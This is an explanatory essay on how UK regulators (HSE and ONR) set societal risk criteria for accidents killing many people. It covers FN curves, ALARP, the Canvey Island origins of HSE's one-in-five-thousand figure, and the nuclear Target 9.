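# Societal risk criteria for accidents that kill many people in UK safety regulation

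## How UK regulators judge risk, and how the risk of large accidents is measured

Societal risk is the risk that one accident kills many people. Safety regulators express it as the frequency of accidents of a given size. Individual risk is the chance per year that an activity kills one particular or typical person. Two regulators in Great Britain consider both when they judge a hazardous plant. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) covers workplaces in general and major hazards such as chemical works, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), formerly part of HSE, covers nuclear sites. Both have published figures for accidents with many deaths. HSE proposes to treat an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 per annum (pa). ONR has a pair of frequencies, called Target 9, for accidents that kill 100 or more. These figures belong to the tolerability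 of risk framework, a wider scheme for deciding how much risk people should have to live with.

### The tolerability of risk framework

The framework came out of the planning inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who reported on the inquiry in 1986, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable for individuals and for society. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after another inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to the whole range of hazards under the Health and Safety at Work Act.

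A risk is "tolerable" here when people are willing to live with it to gain some benefit and trust that somebody is controlling it properly. They still want the operator to keep it under review and reduce it where possible. HSE used "accept" to mean taking a risk "pretty well as it is".

HSE draws the framework as a triangle with risk increasing towards the top, and divides it into three regions:

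- **Unacceptable.** The regulator rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons for keeping the activity.
- **Tolerable.** The activity may go ahead if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is comparable to those that people regard as trivial in daily life, and the regulator does not usually ask for more.

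The boundaries for individual risk are numerical. The upper limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, which HSE chose because it was about the highest risk that any substantial group in British industry ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, ran a higher risk. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, HSE set the limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 per year. This happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower boundary, between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk, is 1 in a million per year for both workers and the public. This is roughly the chance of dying from an electric shock at home, and HSE judged that a risk this small does not make people change their ordinary behaviour.

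HSE described these numbers as guidelines to be used with common sense, and remarked that the upper limits "rarely bite". Most industries have death rates far below them. In 1999/2000 the rate was 1 in 21,438 among construction workers and 1 in 388,565 in the service sector. Michael Barnes QC, who conducted the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed a stricter limit for the public of 1 in 100,000 pa. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large plants in any industry and adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations.

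ALARP is a legal duty that predates the framework. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the courts read those words in light of a 1949 case, Edwards v National Coal Board. An operator considering a further safety measure must weigh the sacrifice in money, time or trouble against the reduction in risk, and may decline the measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to that reduction. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its current guide for inspectors, reduces this test to asking what more the operator could do and why the operator should not do it.

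The law does not set a ratio at which a safety measure's cost becomes grossly disproportionate to its benefit. At the Sizewell B inquiry, John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested ratios of up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public, and around ten for higher risks to the public. At a ratio of ten, a measure that prevents £1 million of expected harm would be worth insisting on at any cost up to about £10 million.

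ONR requires operators to reduce risks to ALARP in every region, not just the middle one, however small the risks are. A risk can remain unacceptable even after the operator has done everything reasonably practicable. Inspectors use the regions mostly to decide where to spend their effort. For nuclear plants, ONR has turned the framework into nine numerical targets, each with a basic safety level (BSL), above which the risk is unacceptable, and a basic safety objective (BSO), below which it is broadly acceptable.

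### What individual risk leaves out

Suppose that two chemical plants each have one possible accident, a gas release that kills everyone living nearby, with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 pa. Ten people live near the first plant and 100,000 live near the second. Every resident bears the same individual risk, 1 in 100,000 pa, which is a tenth of the limit for the public. The plants are therefore equally safe when measured by individual risk, even though the accident would kill 10,000 times as many people at the second plant.

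In 1992 HSE conceded, in an appendix to its nuclear document, that "the number of individuals at risk is also important". *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook from Delft University of Technology, gives the example of a car with a technical fault that has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing a death. If the maker sells 1,000 of these cars, the fault causes one death a century on average. If it sells 10 million, the fault causes 100 deaths a year on average and there may well be an outcry, though each owner's risk is the same.

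One remedy is to calculate expected deaths, the average number of deaths per year, which shows the difference between the plants. The figure is 10 × 1/100,000, or 0.0001 per year, for the plant by the hamlet and 1 per year for the plant by the city.

Individual risk and expected deaths do not show whether people die one at a time or together. Suppose the city also has dangerous roads that kill residents one at a time, and each of its 100,000 residents has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying on them. The roads and the plant then have the same individual risk and the same expected deaths. Yet the roads kill somebody in most years, while the plant will probably kill nobody for many thousands of years and may then kill the whole city in one accident. Some people hold that one accident killing N people is worse than N accidents killing one each, a view known as multiple-fatality aversion.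 Others hold that the two are equally bad. Applying either view to a real plant requires a measure that shows how the deaths are grouped into accidents.

### Building an FN curve

The usual measure of the risk of large accidents is the FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. To draw one, an analyst lists the accidents a plant could have and estimates how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. The example below uses an invented plant with only three possible accidents.

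| Accident | Deaths | Frequency of this accident (pa) | F(N), frequency of accidents with at least this many deaths (pa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0111 |
| Explosion | 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011 |
| Gas cloud | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last column is cumulative. F(1) is the sum of all three frequencies, since every accident on the list kills at least one person. F(10) leaves out the small fire, and F(100) includes only the gas cloud. F does not change between the listed sizes. For example, F(2) is 0.0011, the same as F(10), because no accident on the list kills between two and nine people. F is zero above 100 deaths.

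The analyst then plots F against N. The curve goes down in steps from left to right and can never rise, because any accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten. Both axes are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase takes up the same length. On linear axes, the rare, large accidents would be squashed against the bottom of the graph. The same sort of curve can describe past accidents. HSE estimated in 1992 that chemical accidents with 100 or more deaths happened about once every four years worldwide, which makes F(100) for the world's chemical industry about 0.25 per year.

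Expected deaths can be read back out of the curve by adding F(N) over every value of N. An accident that kills ten people counts towards F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(10), so it enters the sum ten times, once for each death. In the example:

- F(1) contributes 0.0111.
- The nine values from F(2) to F(10) contribute 9 × 0.0011 = 0.0099.
- The ninety values from F(11) to F(100) contribute 90 × 0.0001 = 0.009.

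The total is 0.03 deaths pa, or one death in about 33 years. Multiplying each accident's frequency by its deaths gives the same answer, 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01. In general

expected deaths = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + ...

The three accidents contribute equally to this total, although the small fire is a hundred times likelier than the gas cloud. Expected deaths also go by the names "potential loss of life" and "expectation value". HSE uses both in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, advice to its inspectors of major chemical sites that it has since withdrawn. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations.)

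### Criterion lines and slopes

An FN curve describes a plant. To judge the plant, a regulator can draw a criterion line on the same graph and ask that the whole curve stay on or below it. The usual form is

F(N) ≤ C/N^a

Here C is the frequency allowed for accidents with one or more deaths, and it fixes the height of the line. The exponent a fixes how steeply the line falls. On logarithmic axes the line is straight and its slope is -a. At slope -1, ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, and at slope -2 a hundred times rarer. With C at 0.01 pa, the allowed frequencies are:

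| Deaths, N or more | Slope -1 | Slope -2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 pa | 1 in 100 pa |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 pa | 1 in 10,000 pa |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 pa | 1 in 1 million pa |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 pa | 1 in 100 million pa |

Regulators have used both slopes. In its withdrawn chemical guidance, HSE assumed a line of slope -1 through its figure for fifty deaths. The middle column of the table shows this line, since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01. The Dutch line for industrial installations has a slope of -2 and a lower C of 0.001. It allows accidents that kill 100 or more people at a frequency of 1 in 10 million pa, a thousand times lower than the HSE line allows. Dutch authorities may approve a plant that exceeds their line, but, as TU Delft explains, they have to justify it. The choice of slope matters more for larger accidents. In the table, the columns for the two slopes agree at one death and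 differ by a factor of a thousand at 1,000 deaths.

### Whether slope -1 is neutral

TU Delft follows common usage in calling a line of slope -1 "risk neutral" and a line of slope -2 "risk averse". For a plant with only one possible accident, "neutral" is exactly right, because the line requires N times the frequency, which is the plant's expected deaths per year, to be no more than C. A plant that might kill one person and a plant that might kill 1,000 therefore face the same limit on average deaths per year.

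The label is open to dispute for most plants, because they have more than one possible accident and F is cumulative. For example, suppose the plant with the fire, the explosion and the gas cloud is tested against the slope -1 line with C at 0.01. Each accident by itself sits exactly on the line, but together they give an F(1) of 0.0111, and the plant fails because the limit is 0.01. If the operator cuts all three frequencies by a tenth, F(1) falls to 0.00999, the whole curve lies just below the line, and the plant passes with expected deaths of 0.027 pa. A second plant has a single possible accident, which kills 100 people at a frequency of 0.00012 pa. Its expected deaths are 0.012 pa, less than half as many, but it fails because the limit at that size is 0.0001. Somebody who cared only about the number of deaths would rank the second plant as the better one.

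There is a second way to look at the label, which is to ask what happens when a plant has accidents of every size and its curve runs exactly along the line. The frequency of accidents with exactly N deaths is then the gap between one value of F and the next:

C/N - C/(N+1) = C/(N(N+1))

For large N this is close to C/N². Accidents that kill exactly 100 people must be about 92 times rarer than accidents that kill exactly ten. But there are many more sizes of accident between 100 and 999 deaths than between 10 and 99, and the total expected deaths in the two bands are nearly the same, at 2.30 × C for the larger accidents and 2.26 × C for the smaller. By this measure the line is neutral, even though the factor of 92 looks like aversion to large accidents.

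Along a line of slope -1, each further tenfold band of accident size adds about 2.3 × C expected deaths, so total expected deaths grow without limit as the largest possible accident grows. Along a line of slope -2, the total never exceeds about 1.64 × C, however large the accidents become.

### Societal risk and societal concern

The vertical scale of the framework's triangle measures individual risk and "societal concerns", a wider category than societal risk. HSE defines societal concerns as the threats from hazards that could damage society and have repercussions for the institutions responsible for protecting people, including Parliament and the government. It gives nuclear power, railway travel and genetic modification as typical examples. Societal risk is the subset of these concerns that arises from many deaths in a single event.

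Many deaths at once are only one cause of such concern. It also tends to arise over hazards that people find hard to judge intuitively, that threaten children or other vulnerable groups, or that put some people at risk while others benefit. HSE adds that an accident can destroy trust in both the regulator and the operator, even when the precautions were very good.

The public can be very concerned about an activity that causes few deaths. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay. Outdoor activities had a low record of deaths, and canoeing would not have stood out on an FN curve. The authorities normally reserved licensing for things like explosives factories and nuclear installations, but the public wanted it for outdoor activities too. From April 1996 commercial providers of certain adventure activities for young people needed a licence.

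In 1992 HSE used "societal risk" in a sense that could cover much more than deaths. It imagined valuing the human, monetary and political consequences of every possible accident, multiplying each value by the accident's probability, and calling the total "detriment". HSE admitted that there were no agreed values for this calculation. It instead used the chance that a typical accident would kill a given number of people, and left the other consequences to judgement. By 2001 the term had narrowed to match that practice. HSE still saw no generally agreed way to weigh a child's death against an elderly person's, or a death from cancer against other deaths, and its only number for societal concerns at an existing plant was for accidents that kill fifty people or more.

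## Where HSE's one-in-five-thousand figure for fifty deaths came from

HSE's figure for accidents that kill 50 people goes back to a study it commissioned in the late 1970s of the risk from the oil, gas and chemical plants at Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Ministers let the plants keep running. In 1991 an advisory committee turned an estimate from Canvey into a limit for accidents that kill 500 people. Ten years later HSE published the same frequency as a limit for accidents that kill 50, and gave no reason for the smaller number of deaths where it set out the figure.

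### The Canvey Island studies

About 33,000 people lived on Canvey Island in 1978. British Gas ran a terminal there for liquefied natural gas delivered by ship, and two other companies, Texaco and London and Coastal Oil Wharves, had tank farms. Oil refineries at Thurrock, on the nearby mainland, held toxic hydrogen fluoride. The only two roads off the island met at a single roundabout. These details come from a Commons debate that August between the local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, and Guy Barnett, a junior environment minister (Hansard, 1978).

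The study began after residents objected to refineries that United Refineries and Occidental had planning permission to build on the island. In 1975 an inspector held an inquiry and recommended that the government revoke United's permission. One of the inquiry's assessors suggested studying all the risks in the area together, including the chance that a fire or explosion at one plant would set off another. The government put off its decision on the refinery and ordered the study in 1976. The Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority did the work for HSE, which published it in June 1978. In a written answer in Hansard (1978), Albert Booth, the Employment Secretary, called it the first inquiry of its kind in the country and probably in the world. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a reference work on chemical plant safety, calls the Canvey study the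 most comprehensive hazard assessment of non-nuclear installations in the UK.

The team visited each plant, identified possible accidents, and estimated how likely each was and how many casualties it would cause. It did the same for the proposed refineries and for dangerous goods moving through the area by road, rail, pipeline and ship. HSE asked the team to err on the side of pessimism. By Braine's account, the results showed that people in the area faced three times the risk of people elsewhere in the country, and that about a third of the area's total risk came from the British Gas terminal. He objected that an average over an area nine miles long hid the much higher risk to families living beside the terminal.

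HSE concluded that no existing plant needed to close if the companies made improvements. Braine told the Commons that, according to HSE, these improvements would cut the risk by half, and probably by three quarters. HSE also had no objection to the new refineries if the companies changed their plans to remove most of the extra risk.

The government accepted HSE's assessment of the existing plants in April 1979. Booth's statement, in Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock* (1979), lists the changes under way. British Gas had emptied a liquefied petroleum gas pipeline and was cutting its stock of the gas from over 12,000 tons to about 3,000. The port authority had set a speed limit of eight knots for ships in the estuary. HSE also advised against further housing developments within about a kilometre of the hazardous installations. It did not recommend moving the people who already lived within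 that distance, and it did not object to the local council's plan to let some individual houses fill the gaps.

HSE published a second Canvey report, with revised estimates, in 1981. That May, a minister told Braine that HSE was also preparing a detailed report on the British Gas terminal for a coming public inquiry (Hansard, 1981). The later criteria are based on one estimate from the second Canvey report, a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 500 people.

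### The 1991 transport study

The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances, which advised HSE's overseeing body, the Health and Safety Commission, needed a standard for judging the risk from dangerous goods on roads and railways and in sea ports. HSE summarised the committee's method in Appendix 4 of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992).

The committee treated Canvey as a community whose societal risk was just tolerable. It plotted 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 pa and drew a line of slope -1 through the point, making no adjustment for aversion to large accidents. The committee used this "local intolerability line" as a benchmark for other ports. Since 500 × 1/5,000 is 0.1, the line allows an accident that kills 100 people at 1 in 1,000 pa and one that kills ten at 1 in 100 pa.

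The committee also set a second kind of line, a "scrutiny level" that depended on how much dangerous material a port handled. It divided Canvey's risk by Canvey's tonnage and multiplied the result by the port's tonnage. A port that handles a tenth as much as Canvey would have a scrutiny level of 1 in 50,000 pa for 500 deaths. A risk near that level calls for a special study of whether the port is doing everything reasonably practicable, even though the risk is well below the intolerability line. A port that handles twice as much as Canvey would have a scrutiny level of 1 in 2,500 pa, which is already intolerable, so only the intolerability line matters there.

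The committee used the same arithmetic to get a scrutiny level for all British ports together, but could not decide whether any level of national risk was intolerable. It also drew a "negligible" line a thousand times lower than the Canvey line.

One test for roads and railways applied the Canvey lines to each major route, so that no community beside a route would face a higher societal risk than Canvey did. The committee also added up the risks for the entire road and rail networks separately, and compared each total with the lines for ports. HSE described the links between these comparisons and the original benchmark as "rather tenuous".

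### From 500 deaths to 50

HSE gave the figure its present form in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which proposed that an accident causing "the death of 50 people or more in a single event" should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The document traced the criterion to Canvey and added that the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances had later endorsed "the limit". But the limit in HSE's summary of the committee's work was for 500 deaths.

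The number 500 in the 1992 summary is unlikely to be a misprint, because it is consistent with another number in the same appendix. HSE was then proposing that the refuge on an offshore platform, where workers shelter from a fire or explosion, should fail less than once in 1,000 years. It plotted this, for illustration, as 100 deaths at 1 in 1,000 per year and remarked that the point fell on the line. The point does fall on a line of slope -1 through 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year, but a line of the same slope through 50 deaths at that frequency would put 100 deaths at 1 in 10,000 per year.

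At slope -1, keeping the frequency and cutting the deaths from 500 to 50 makes the whole line ten times stricter:

| Deaths, N or more | Line through 500 deaths (1991) | Line through 50 deaths (from the 2001 figure) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 pa | 1 in 1,000 pa |
| 50 | 1 in 500 pa | 1 in 5,000 pa |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 pa | 1 in 10,000 pa |
| 500 | 1 in 5,000 pa | 1 in 50,000 pa |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 pa | 1 in 100,000 pa |

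The change also puts Canvey's risk above the limit that HSE derived from it. Every accident that kills 500 people also kills at least 50, so if Canvey's frequency for 500 deaths was 1 in 5,000 pa, its frequency for 50 or more was at least that high. Canvey could meet the 2001 figure only if it had no possible accidents that would kill between 50 and 499 people, which is unlikely for a place with so many tanks, pipes and ships. If its FN curve followed the committee's line, the frequency for 50 or more was 1 in 500 pa, ten times the limit.

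HSE may have meant to tighten the limit, or it may have made a mistake. It said that some of its criteria for accidents with many deaths were under review, but not which ones or why. One possible justification, which HSE did not offer, is that the 2001 figure is for a single industrial activity, while the 1991 limit was for the risk to a whole community, which at Canvey came from several companies' plants. If several plants share the risk to a community, each should be allowed only part of the total. This could explain some tightening but probably not a factor of ten, since the British Gas terminal alone accounted for about a third of the risk at Canvey in the first study.

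### What the 2001 figure covers

HSE defined a single major industrial activity as one whose risk is assessed as a whole. Its examples are all the chemical manufacturing and storage units one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line carrying dangerous goods. The figure applies to the combined frequency of every accident at the site that could kill 50 or more people.

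Two companies with neighbouring sites each get their own allowance of 1 in 5,000 a year, so the people living beside them could face a risk of up to 2 in 5,000 a year of an accident this size without either site exceeding the limit. This is odd for a criterion that came from Canvey, where, as Booth told Parliament in 1979, the concern was more about the number of installations in a small area than about any one of them.

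HSE meant the figure particularly for cases where there is some choice about whether to accept the hazard, such as when a company wants to keep operating a chemical works next to a housing estate. It said its criteria for accidents that kill many people applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Like HSE's other numbers, the criteria were guidelines and not "rigid benchmarks".

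For new housing near an existing plant, HSE starts from individual risk rather than this figure. Individual risk here is the chance per year that a hypothetical resident receives at least a dangerous dose of heat, blast or toxic gas. For most housing, HSE advises against any significant development where that chance is above 10 in a million, and does not object on safety grounds where it is below 1 in a million. HSE treats new housing and existing sites differently because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with making an existing site reduce a similar risk.

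### Whether Canvey can support a national limit

HSE argues that experts estimated the risk at Canvey, Parliament discussed it, and ministers judged it just tolerable once the companies had made improvements. HSE concludes that a higher risk at a similar site is intolerable. The argument holds only if somebody accepted the risk on society's behalf and that risk was the highest society would accept.

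The people who bore the risk did not agree to it. About a thousand of them went to a public meeting in June 1978 to hear the study team, which according to Braine "totally failed to convince them" that new refineries would add little to the danger. The council then passed a resolution opposing any refinery on the island. Most of the anger was about the refineries, but Braine also wanted British Gas to move its terminal somewhere remote. Hansard (1979) records that he called the existing risks unacceptable in a debate that March, and Hansard (1980) shows that he was still protesting in May 1980. *CANVEY*, a study of how the islanders reacted, notes that many of them saw no benefit to themselves from the industries that put them at risk. Many islanders seem to have lacked both the benefit and the trust that HSE's definition of a tolerable risk requires.

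HSE can answer that its definition refers to the willingness of society as a whole and does not require everyone's agreement. In 1992 it wrote that disputes over major risks can only be settled through public discussion, representative institutions and the law. Canvey had plenty of all three, and ministers answerable to Parliament took the decision. This is a reasonable defence of their right to decide but weaker evidence of where the limit lies, because the 1979 statement does not mention a frequency or call the risk "tolerable". Booth said that the plants did not need to close and that the improvements were making Canvey significantly safer. The estimate of 1 in 5,000 came from the second report, two years later. Ministers may have judged the revised risk just tolerable then, but HSE did not cite a statement in which they did so.

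Much of the argument depends on the word "just". If ministers let a plant run, they regard its risk as low enough, but they might have accepted a risk five times higher. Canvey would then show that the limit is at least 1 in 5,000 for 500 deaths, but not how much higher it is. If the residents were right that the risk was already too high, the limit is lower. The decision to let the plant run doesn't show which is true.

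Costs and benefits complicate the inference further. HSE's framework rules out an unacceptable risk whatever the benefits. Yet when HSE published the first study, Booth said that it would help with decisions that could affect jobs and the economy as well as local people. Around the same time, HSE refused permission to store 1,200 tons of liquefied petroleum gas at Flixborough, the scene of an earlier chemical disaster. Braine asked, in Hansard's *Liquefied gas storage*, why it allowed ten times as much at Canvey, near a far larger population. This was probably because the Flixborough store was only a proposal, while the one at Canvey already existed. If so, ministers accepted the risk at Canvey to avoid closing working plants, and their decision doesn't establish what risk they would refuse whatever the benefits.

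HSE knew that it was applying one case to many, and called this "reading across". It thought this was justified because the hazards in the transport study resembled those at Canvey, and because inquiries, ministers and Parliament had examined Canvey closely. It also saw "little sign of serious challenge" to this kind of work, except from industry over cost. In 2001 it conceded that FN curves had drawbacks but found them helpful "in the absence of much else".

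The resemblance is a good reason to use Canvey as a guide for other tank farms, gas terminals and ports, and a regulator needs some starting point for judging them. The lack of challenge is weaker evidence, since few people outside the industry would have read a technical study of transport risks, and the public had objected loudly to the plants themselves. A single contested decision about an unusual island can serve as a precedent, but it doesn't show what the whole country will tolerate, and the unexplained change from 500 deaths to 50 makes it a weaker precedent.

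### Turning one point into a line

By itself, the fifty-death point is a crude test. Suppose one site's only possible accident would kill 50 people and another's would kill 5,000. If each accident has a frequency of 1 in 6,000 per year, both sites pass. An accident that kills 49 people does not count, however often it happens. To judge accidents of other sizes, an analyst has to draw a line through the point, which requires a slope.

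The slope makes a large difference. At 500 deaths, a line of slope -2 through the point would allow accidents at 1 in 500,000 pa, which is ten times stricter than the line of slope -1. At ten deaths, it would allow them at 1 in 200 pa, which is five times looser. At one death, it would allow a fatal accident every two years.

When HSE published the point in 2001, it did not choose a slope, but referred readers to another publication for ways of extrapolating to other numbers of deaths. It chose a slope later, in its 2012 guidance on chemical sites, which has since been withdrawn. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, explains how HSE put the guidance together. HSE started from the 2001 point and a 1998 study of societal risk by David Ball and Peter Floyd, and used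 a slope of -1, which its Risk Assessment Policy Unit had confirmed. It then added a second line a hundred times lower, with the tolerable region above it and the broadly acceptable region below.

The lower line allows one or more deaths at 1 in 10,000 a year, the same frequency as the transport committee's negligible line in 1991. The upper line fell by a factor of ten between 1991 and 2012, so the gap between the two lines shrank from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 100.

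The guidance also described risks above the upper line as "uncomfortably high", whereas the 2001 figure marked the start of "intolerable" risk. Stanley and his co-authors suspect that HSE chose the milder words because its policy was not to enforce reductions in societal risk at that level, though they say industry treats the two terms as the same.

HSE therefore supports some parts of the line more strongly than others. It published the point as a proposal in a general statement of policy, but gave the slope and the lower line only to its own inspectors, in guidance it no longer maintains. Companies may set their own criteria, but in the experience of Stanley and colleagues, a chemical site that does so usually has to show that its criteria are at least as strict as HSE's.

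### How industry applies the line

Many chemical companies use these criteria in layer of protection analysis, which assesses one possible accident at a time. The analyst estimates how often something could start the accident, such as a pump overfilling a tank, and how often every independent safeguard would then fail to stop it. If the resulting frequency is above the company's target, the company needs another safeguard, often an automatic shutdown system, and the size of the gap determines how reliable that system must be. A mistake in the target therefore leads to either too little protection or money wasted on unnecessary protection.

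A common mistake is to compare a single accident with a limit meant for the whole site. Suppose a plant has ten possible accidents, each of which would kill ten people. HSE's line limits the total frequency of accidents of that size to 1 in 1,000 pa. An analyst who checks each accident separately could pass all ten at 1 in 1,000 pa, although their combined frequency would be 1 in 100 pa, ten times the limit. Nicholls and Smith (2020), in *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, call it "meaningless" to apply HSE's criteria to part of a site's risk without adjusting them.

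Stanley and his co-authors propose an adjustment. For an existing site, they start halfway down the tolerable region on the logarithmic graph, at a tenth of the upper line's frequency, and divide by ten again on the assumption that the site has about ten possible accidents of similar size. This gives a target of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, a hundred times stricter than the upper line. For a new site they start from the broadly acceptable line, which gives a target of 1 in a million a year. They admit that the assumption of ten accidents is very generic and will often be wrong. They prefer a fuller analysis for accidents that would kill more than ten people, so they give no target for fifty deaths, the number for which HSE published a figure.

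Analysts also confuse societal risk with individual risk. The limit for an individual is the same however many others are in danger, but some reason that if the limit for one person is 1 in 100,000 pa, the limit for ten people must be 1 in a million. Others compare the frequency of an accident that kills one worker directly with the individual limit. If six operators take turns at a post and an accident there would kill whoever is on duty, each of them bears only a sixth of the risk from that accident. Each also faces other dangers at the plant, which the comparison leaves out.

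Both papers come from the same consultancy, RAS Ltd, and draw mainly on its work with clients, so they cannot show how common these mistakes are across the industry. The consultants report finding similar plants whose targets differed by a factor of ten or more without clear justification. They have also seen analyses of minor accidents that wrongly specified a highly reliable shutdown system, and other analyses in which several errors happened to cancel out.

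Nicholls and Smith also object to the weight companies put on the numbers. The law does not mention tolerability, which HSE added in guidance as an aid to judgement. In their experience, companies have become so intent on meeting numerical targets that they overlook the ALARP duty and stop looking for the best way to make the plant safer.

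## The nuclear target for accidents killing a hundred or more

Nuclear sites in Great Britain have a societal risk figure of their own. It is the last of nine numerical targets in ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which inspectors use to judge whether an operator has shown that its site is safe. Target 9 concerns "the total risk of 100 or more fatalities, either immediate or eventual", from accidents at a site that expose people to ionising radiation. It has two levels:

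- The basic safety level (BSL) is 1 x 10^-5 pa, or once in 100,000 years on average.
- The basic safety objective (BSO) is 1 x 10^-7 pa, or once in 10 million years.

If a site ran for 60 years with its risk exactly at the BSL, the chance of such an accident in that time would be about 1 in 1,700. At the BSO, it would be about 1 in 170,000.

### What the target counts

The two frequencies are totals for a whole site. If a site has two reactors and a fuel store, the operator adds together the frequencies of all accidents at the three that could kill 100 or more people. Target 8 applies to each facility separately. It limits how often accidents may give a person off the site a certain dose of radiation, however many people receive that dose. Its highest band covers doses above 1,000 millisieverts (mSv), a thousand times the annual legal limit for a member of the public, and has a BSL of 1 in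 10,000 pa. If every accident in that band killed at least 100 people, a reactor that just met this BSL would exceed the BSL of Target 9 by a factor of ten.

The target covers deaths on and off the site, including deaths from cancer years after the accident, which ONR expects to outnumber the immediate ones. It covers only deaths from radiation, because the principles exclude conventional hazards unless they directly affect nuclear safety. An explosion at a nuclear site that killed 100 people by its blast alone would not count.

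ONR describes the target as a "surrogate" for the wider concerns that a major accident would cause. An accident that kills 100 people through radiation is also likely to cause a lot of environmental damage and high cleanup costs, though the target does not measure these directly. Operators must still consider all these effects when they show that risks are ALARP.

Target 9 has no legal force. Some other targets include legal limits on radiation doses, which ONR labels as such, but neither level of Target 9 is a legal limit. ONR tells its inspectors that the tolerability framework "has no legal status" and is not in itself a basis for recommending particular actions. The law requires operators to reduce risks to ALARP whether or not they meet the target.

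### How operators and inspectors use the figure

The operator estimates the total with a probabilistic safety analysis (PSA), a model of how often a plant's possible accidents occur and how much harm they do. The analyst first identifies the accidents that could release enough radioactive material to kill 100 people. How many would actually die depends strongly on the weather, since wind may carry the material over a city or out to sea, and rain may bring it down along the way. The analyst therefore runs each release through the range of weather that the site normally gets, and counts only the share of cases in which at least 100 people die. The site in this example is invented:

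| Release | Frequency (per million years) | Share of weather in which 100 or more die | Contribution to the total (per million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Medium | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Large | 0.3 | 100% | 0.3 |
| All | | | 1.8 |

In these units the BSL is 10 and the BSO is 0.1. The site's total lies between them, in the tolerable region. The medium release contributes most to the total, so an inspector would naturally look there for improvements.

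If the total is above the BSL, the inspector should seriously consider formal enforcement. If it is below the BSO, the inspector need not press for further improvements and only needs to check that the operator's analysis is sound.

ONR does not expect a detailed calculation for every target in every safety case. It asks operators to extend their analysis to Target 9 when an accident could give someone off the site a dose above about 1,000 mSv, where prompt death also becomes a concern. It describes the target as a guide to whether a more detailed analysis is worth doing.

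Inspectors should also treat the numbers as approximate. Suppose an operator refines some data and its estimated total falls from 1.05 x 10^-5 pa to 0.95 x 10^-5 pa. The estimate has crossed the BSL, but the site is no safer. ONR warns inspectors not to get drawn into arguments over such revisions, and to take a pessimistic view when an estimate only just meets a target.

ONR wrote the targets for its inspectors, but designers also take them into account. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety case for the UK EPR reactor, gives design objectives that match the BSOs for risk to workers and the public.

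### From a limit on releases to a count of deaths

HSE's nuclear inspectorate, the forerunner of ONR, published its first safety principles for reactors in 1979 and a separate set for nuclear chemical plants in 1983. At the Sizewell B inquiry, Layfield noticed that the principles differed from the design criteria of the Central Electricity Generating Board, which wanted to build the station. He recommended a review to remove avoidable inconsistencies. HSE amended the principles in 1988, when it published its first tolerability document, and rewrote them in 1992 to accompany the second.

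By then Barnes had reported on the Hinkley Point inquiry. According to ONR's summary, he found that an event causing between one hundred and several hundred deaths, immediate or eventual, should not happen more than once in 100,000 years. HSE adopted this view in its 1992 tolerability document. The Independent's report on the document, *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*, put the toll of a major accident at between 100 and 1,000 deaths over many years, mostly from cancer.

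Principle P44 of the rewritten principles, HSE's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Plants* (1992), limited how often a plant could have a "large release" of radioactivity, rather than counting deaths. A large release was more than 10,000 terabecquerels (TBq) of iodine-131, more than 200 TBq of caesium-137, or an amount of other material with similar consequences. One terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. The BSL was 1 in 100,000 a year and the BSO was 1 in 10 million a year, the same frequencies as in Target 9.

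HSE used iodine to represent short-term harm to health and caesium to represent lasting contamination. It chose a quantity of iodine that might eventually cause between one hundred and several hundred cancer deaths, which linked P44 to Barnes's finding. The quantity of caesium was about 0.1% of the amount in the Sizewell B reactor. HSE noted that the definition covered releases far smaller than the one at Chernobyl.

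HSE preferred to measure releases because it wanted its judgements to depend on the design and operation of the plant, and as little as possible on how many people lived nearby. Measuring releases also meant that operators did not need a full analysis of the harm an accident would do off the site.

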